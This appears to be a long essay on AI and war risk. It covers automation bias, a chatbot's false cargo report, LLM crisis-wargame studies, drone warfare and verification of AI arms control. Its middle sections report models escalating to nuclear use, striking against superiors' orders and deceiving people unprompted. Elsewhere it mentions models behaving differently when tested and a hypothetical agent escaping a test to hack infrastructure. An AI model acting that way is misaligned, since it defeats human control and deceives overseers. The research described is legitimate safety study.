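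Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on Perimeter, argued that the system made war by mistake less likely. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that his forces could retaliate even if the attack killed him. This is a good argument for automating retaliation rather than the first response to a warning. However, it depends on the sensors working correctly and on a few officers, cut off from everyone else, correctly judging whether their country had come under nuclear attack.

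### Trusting the machine too much

Unlike Petrov, who doubted his computers, other operators have trusted false alarms. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq for an enemy missile. The crew fired, killing both airmen. A Pentagon panel later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

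In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from AI. People who knew a little about AI were especially likely to rely on it too much, while those with more experience relied on it in a more balanced way. The participants were members of the public, so trained officers might behave differently. Several sources told CNN that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*.

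Chip.pl's *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026) argues that presenting the chatbot's answer as a standard report gave it an authority it did not deserve. People who read a chatbot's answer know where it came from, but the officers who received the report had reason to think that an analyst had established the facts. The article also notes that people asked the question, sent out the report, prepared the operation and cancelled it. A rule that merely required human involvement would therefore not have prevented the mistake.

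The chances for error are growing. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* reports that more than 1.3 million American defence personnel had used their department's AI platform, GenAI.mil, entering tens of millions of prompts in five months. Most of this work is surely routine, but if one prompt in a million led to a dangerous false report, 30 million prompts would produce 30 of them. American officials told CNN that there was no single standard for verifying what these tools produce.

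### Language models in crisis games

An official who uses a chatbot to read a cargo list might also ask it how to respond to a crisis. Researchers have had language models play governments in simulated crises to study what advice the models might give.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and others, describes an early experiment in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, ran imaginary countries. The games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. Fujimoto and Benz report that all the models escalated, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common, and nuclear attacks were rare. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was especially violent, and gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for one nuclear attack.

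Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones have also escalated. In *Nuclear Deployed* (2025), Rongwu Xu and colleagues ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1. Some models carried out nuclear strikes that their superiors had forbidden, some used deception without being told to, and better reasoning did not prevent this behaviour.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or made a real concession, though they sometimes reduced the violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when the game had no fixed end but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

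These three studies had no human players. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared older OpenAI models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models often agreed with the experts on general strategy, but they could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario strongly affected them. The simulated advisers hardly argued, even when the researchers described them as pacifists or sociopaths. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied American war games from the Cold War and found that the officials and experts who played them were usually reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

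We cannot infer from the experiments how often an AI adviser would start a real war. Each designer decides which actions are available, and offering a detailed menu of nuclear options may encourage the models to use them. The models have also learned from novels, histories and strategy papers full of escalating crises, so they may be imitating the escalation in those texts. They may also recognise that they are in a game. No government is known to have given a language model the power to launch nuclear weapons.

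The experiments give governments a reason not to assume that a model will be calmer than a person. A model that escalates in a game could give a frightened official aggressive advice in a clear, confident style. Payne's result with deadlines is particularly worrying because deadlines are common in real crises.

### When machines replace soldiers

If a state can fight with machines instead of soldiers, it loses less in a war, and Fearon's bargaining theory implies that this leaves less room for error in negotiations. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 10, each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and each would suffer losses of 2 whether or not it won. Each expects 3 from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each at least 3. If machines reduce the losses to 0.5, each expects 4.5 from fighting. They can still agree to divide the territory equally, but fewer other divisions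 will satisfy them both.

Now suppose each side mistakenly thinks it has a 60% chance of winning. If war would cause each side losses worth 2, each wants at least 4, so they can still agree. If the losses would be only 0.5, each wants at least 5.5, and there is not enough territory to satisfy both. Lower losses can therefore turn a harmless mistake into a cause of war.

Some evidence suggests that people are more willing to fight when they can send machines instead of soldiers. In survey experiments, James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found that Americans were more willing to support an attack by drones than one by ground troops. But losing a machine may provoke less retaliation than losing a soldier. Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019. President Trump approved strikes in response, then called them off, saying they might kill 150 people and would be disproportionate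 to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg also found that players in war games were more willing to send drones than piloted aircraft but reacted less strongly when they lost them.

Cheap machines could therefore cause more small clashes, each less likely to escalate. But a major war would still be very destructive. Drones have helped to kill and wound enormous numbers of people in Ukraine, and machines at the front would not protect a city from nuclear weapons. A government might start a small fight because it expects to lose only machines, then end up in a war it would never have chosen.

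### Smaller wars as testing grounds

In August 2026 Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argued that researchers had paid too little attention to civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that do not set great powers directly against each other. One of their concerns is that armies use such wars to test AI, which speeds up competition between the great powers. The steps of this argument are not equally secure:

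1. **Armies test AI in smaller wars.** This is well established. In Ukraine, for example, both sides have used drones that can steer themselves towards a target after losing contact with the pilot.
2. **The lessons spread.** Kempkey and colleagues say that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange such knowledge. This is also fairly secure for drones, but less so for advanced AI. When they discuss the spread of drone warfare to Mexican cartels, they note that what has spread so far is human skill, not knowledge of AI.
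3. **The great powers arm faster.** They judge this likely. It is hard to measure, because the United States and China would be competing anyway.
4. **Faster arming makes a great-power war more likely.** This is the weakest step. Kempkey and colleagues say it depends partly on whether the new technology favours attack or defence.

They add that they judged the direction of each effect, not its size, and that smaller countries and armed groups may not get very capable AI soon.

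The Spanish Civil War of 1936 to 1939 shows that governments can also draw the wrong lessons from testing weapons in a war. Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union tried out weapons there. German pilots developed tactics that served them well in the Second World War, but the Soviet Union broke up its large tank corps in 1939, partly because of what it thought it had learned in Spain. A government that had tested its AI only against a weak opponent might similarly misjudge how the AI would perform against a strong one.

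A small war can also draw in great powers directly. Kempkey and colleagues estimate this risk by multiplying the number of smaller wars by the chances that great powers join opposite sides, that the conflict then escalates, and that attempts to calm the crisis fail. For example, if five smaller wars begin each year, great powers take opposite sides in 10% of them, 20% of those escalate, and diplomacy resolves 90% of these crises, the risk of a great-power war is 1% a year. If AI made crises faster and more confusing, so that diplomacy resolved only 80%, the risk would double.

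These numbers are invented. No Cold War proxy conflict led to war between the United States and the Soviet Union, though Kempkey and colleagues think this was due to careful management that sometimes barely succeeded. Leaders usually had hours to decide and could talk to each other, which helped.

### How AI could prevent such a war

Better defences would make it easier for a country to respond calmly to an attack. In April 2024 Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, which shot down nearly all of them with help from its allies. Because the attack did little damage, Israel could limit its response, and the exchange soon ended. AI could improve such defences. But a defence that could stop a rival's nuclear missiles might frighten the rival, so the benefit is clearest for defences against smaller attacks.

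AI also does not get tired, panic or want revenge. On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats when an airliner took off from Iran. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The captain gave the order to fire, and the missiles killed all 290 people on board the plane. A system that pointed out the contradiction might have saved the passengers and crew.

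But human emotions can sometimes help. Petrov found it hard to believe that anyone would start a nuclear war, which helped him reach the right answer. The language models in Payne's games showed no comparable reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

The best argument for AI may be that it could check information quickly. In 1983 it could have compared the satellite warning with radar and other evidence within seconds, and reported that nothing else supported it. Kempkey and colleagues also see a role for AI in managing crises and verifying information. But these benefits depend on governments using the saved time to check more carefully. Intelligence officials told CNN that analysts were instead under pressure to produce and share reports faster.

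## Can governments agree on limits?

Governments can most easily agree on AI limits that they would gain little by breaking. By late 2026, China and the United States had affirmed that people should control the use of nuclear weapons, and were setting up a channel to warn each other about AI accidents. But no treaty limits how capable a state's AI may become. Inspectors could probably monitor the largest data centres, so governments could agree to limit the biggest AI projects if they wanted to.

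### What China, Russia and the United States have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government published this in its own account of the meeting, but they did not sign a treaty, so the commitment is not legally binding. Neither government explained how it would prove that it was keeping its word. The commitment also does not cover AI systems that warn a president of incoming missiles.

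In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the agreement also included a channel for reporting AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

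The channel could be useful. Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the computers of a Chinese power company. Without a quick warning, China might think the American government had attacked it. But a channel works only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

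Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their officials had reportedly spent weeks discussing limits on AI in nuclear command systems, though Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals* describes Russia as cautious because such limits could reduce its freedom of action. The text the leaders released, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. Its four points concern UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear weapons.

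The three leaders repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing the risks, but set no date for it. Their officials could raise AI in that dialogue. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

Bessent described the most relevant promise from Shenzhen the next day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in a separate meeting that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this promise. On the Chinese side, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for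 continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention military operations.

Bessent did not define "major" or "involved". People were involved at every step when an American chatbot's mistake nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

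### The talks on autonomous weapons

The latest United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate a treaty. Governments instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The conference replaced the word "negotiate" with "develop" because some delegations objected to it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

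About 100 countries wanted binding rules on killer robots soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains that the talks take place under a convention with 128 members, any of which can block a decision. A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee that needs only a majority to decide, 163 states had called for negotiations.

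The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026)). Supporters of the treaty could negotiate it outside the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as Canada and other countries did with a landmine ban in the 1990s after talks under that convention had produced only weak rules. More than 160 countries joined the landmine ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack.

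A separate series of summits on military AI has involved weaker commitments and is losing support. About 60 governments, including China and the United States, endorsed a statement at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed a list of principles. China and the United States declined, even though the principles were not binding.

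None of these efforts restricts what a government does to its own people. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, requires governments to protect human rights when they use the technology. But it exempts activities that protect national security, and most governments would describe the surveillance of dissidents that way. China did not join the negotiations.

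### Why missiles were easier

Missiles are large objects that somebody has to build, move and store, so inspectors can examine them closely. The 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles required the Soviet Union to give up its SS-20 missile but let it keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. According to Fujimoto and Benz, inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads, which differed because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one.

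A government could destroy one copy of an AI model in front of inspectors and keep another hidden on a disk. Inspectors also could not tell from the model whether it was meant for civilian or military use, since it can serve both. Fujimoto and Benz add that researchers cannot yet examine a model's internal workings well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

A limit on what AI can do would also require a test that both sides trusted. Current tests give conflicting results about how capable models are, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. The US-China dialogue could help by producing shared tests, even if the two countries agreed on nothing else.

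AI also advances faster than diplomats can negotiate. The United States and Russia needed about a year to negotiate New START, their last nuclear treaty, which expired in February 2026. If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in the two years the Geneva experts have. A limit could easily be out of date before governments ratify it.

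A government that signs a treaty on AI would have to make its private developers obey it. The White House accord of September 2026 would not be enough, because it is voluntary.

### What inspectors could check

Inspectors could check the hardware, because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make the best ones.

Suppose a treaty required inspections of any training run that used more than 10^26 calculations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 calculations a second in practice. A data centre with 100,000 of them would reach the limit in about a month. It would need around 150 megawatts of electricity, as much as a small city. Its buildings, power lines and cooling equipment would be visible in satellite images. A site with 1,000 chips would be easy to hide but would take about eight years to reach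 the limit.

The difficult cases are in between. A site with 10,000 chips would take less than ten months and use about 15 megawatts, so it could pass for an ordinary data centre. To find it, inspectors would have to know where the chips had gone. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a system that would work roughly like this:

1. Chip makers report their sales, so inspectors know how many chips each owner should have.
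2. Every chip occasionally records a digital fingerprint of the model it is training.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read these records.
4. The developer hands over the history of the training run, and inspectors repeat small parts of it to check that it produces the recorded model.

Inspectors would need to check only a sample of chips. If 1% of the chips at a declared site were doing forbidden work, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

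A chip's response time could also help to prove where it is. A signal cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a signal goes from a server in Singapore to a chip and back within four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away and cannot be in China.

Inspectors who counted only the chips inside China would underestimate what Chinese developers could use, because Chinese companies can also rent computing power in other countries. The US Commerce Department moved to restrict such rentals on 16 November. Renshaw and Hunnicutt mention reports that Nvidia chips were reaching China through Southeast Asia. Bessent says China is buying few American chips because it wants to make its own. If it succeeds, foreign companies' sales records will cover a shrinking share of China's chips.

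Better software would weaken these checks too. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. After about 27 months at that rate, a tenth of the chips would be enough to reach the same level.

Chip inspections would do little to enforce promises about human control. A drone that needs a pilot's approval to fire may need only a software update to fire without it. A foreign inspector would also have trouble telling whether an officer considered a computer's advice or just pressed a button. The promise Bessent described is therefore much harder to verify than a limit on giant data centres would be.

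### Two lessons from the Cold War

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. They chose launchers because satellites could count them. The agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, so both countries put several on one missile and added thousands of warheads over the next decade. When a treaty limits what inspectors can count, competition moves to things they can't. A cap on data centres would give developers more reason to improve their software, so governments would have to tighten the cap regularly.

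The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty that banned biological weapons, which opened for signature in 1972. The treaty had no inspectors. The Soviet Union then expanded its secret weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

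A promise not to misuse a technology with civilian uses is therefore hard to trust unless other countries can check what the laboratories are doing. For AI, this could mean inspectors, or protection for employees who report a violation. A cheating government would not protect its own whistleblowers, but other countries could offer them asylum, as Britain did for Pasechnik.

### Restraint, resilience or a slowdown

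RAND researcher Michael Mazarr wants China and the United States to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he suggests that they also cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to design biological weapons, and avoid using new AI abilities in ways that look like an attempt to subjugate others. He accepts that mistrust is too deep for promises alone to work. The main part of his plan is resilience, which includes protecting power grids, improving cybersecurity and preparing people to cope when systems fail.

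Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no country suddenly gains power over all the others. The more likely danger would then be a growing series of separate attacks and accidents, which a resilient society could survive. If he is wrong and AI improves suddenly, better defences for the power grid may not help much. He also wants the United States to keep investing to avoid falling behind, but China may be unable to tell this from racing to win.

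RAND's "Rideout" strategy also relies on resilience, but the United States could start it immediately, without a promise from China or anyone else. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against new AI-enabled weapons. They compare this to the changes that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. But the strategy does not try to limit the pace of AI development, so it would not give researchers more time to learn how to control AI.

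Employees of AI companies asked for that extra time in an open letter of July 2026, calling for a coordinated slowdown. They wanted it coordinated because anyone who slows down alone may only hand the lead to somebody less careful. If everyone's progress slowed by half, the length of the tasks AI can complete would grow about threefold in a year instead of tenfold. The slowdown would also give governments time to build defences and negotiate, but it requires far more trust or verification than the two RAND proposals.

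American officials have sent mixed signals about a slowdown. Bessent insists that American companies must keep their lead, which he considers the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA. But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump said he and Xi both wanted regulations.

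China might have its own objection to limits on AI. It has long refused to limit its nuclear weapons until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*, those two countries have more than 5,000 warheads each, several times as many as China. A country that is behind in AI could similarly see a slowdown as a way to keep it behind, unless the limits left it some room to catch up.

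Governments can combine parts of these strategies. Resilience is useful whatever happens, and governments give up little by promising not to attack data centres. A slowdown would be most valuable if AI began to improve very quickly, but governments would then have the least time to arrange one. They would therefore be wise to develop inspections before they agree on whether inspections are needed.

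### Do limits favour cheats?

The usual objection to limits is that honest countries would obey them while dishonest ones secretly broke them. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows this can happen. The objection is strongest for superintelligence, because a country that cheated might gain power over all the others. It is weaker for a ban on letting computers launch nuclear weapons, since a government that broke it would gain little and might destroy itself by accident.

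Supporters of arms control reply that inspectors do not have to catch every violation. Paul Nitze, who negotiated with the Soviet Union for several American presidents, argued that they only have to catch serious ones early enough for the other side to respond. A giant data centre would be about as hard to hide as the large Soviet radar that American satellites found under construction near Krasnoyarsk in 1983. A treaty on missile defence did not allow a radar there. The United States protested for years, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the unfinished radar.

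Suppose two countries agree to pause, but one secretly continues with a tenth of its chips. If progress is proportional to the number of chips, the country that cheats makes only about five weeks of normal progress in a year. If inspectors have a 10% chance of finding the secret project each month, it has a 28% chance of staying hidden for a year and an 8% chance of staying hidden for two.

This calculation would be too optimistic if the secret project used AI to speed up its research, because a small lead could then grow quickly. It also assumes that the other country would act on what inspectors found. To be able to respond, honest governments would need to keep their researchers and data centres ready to resume work. A cheat would then have less to gain, but each side might suspect the other of preparing to break the agreement first.
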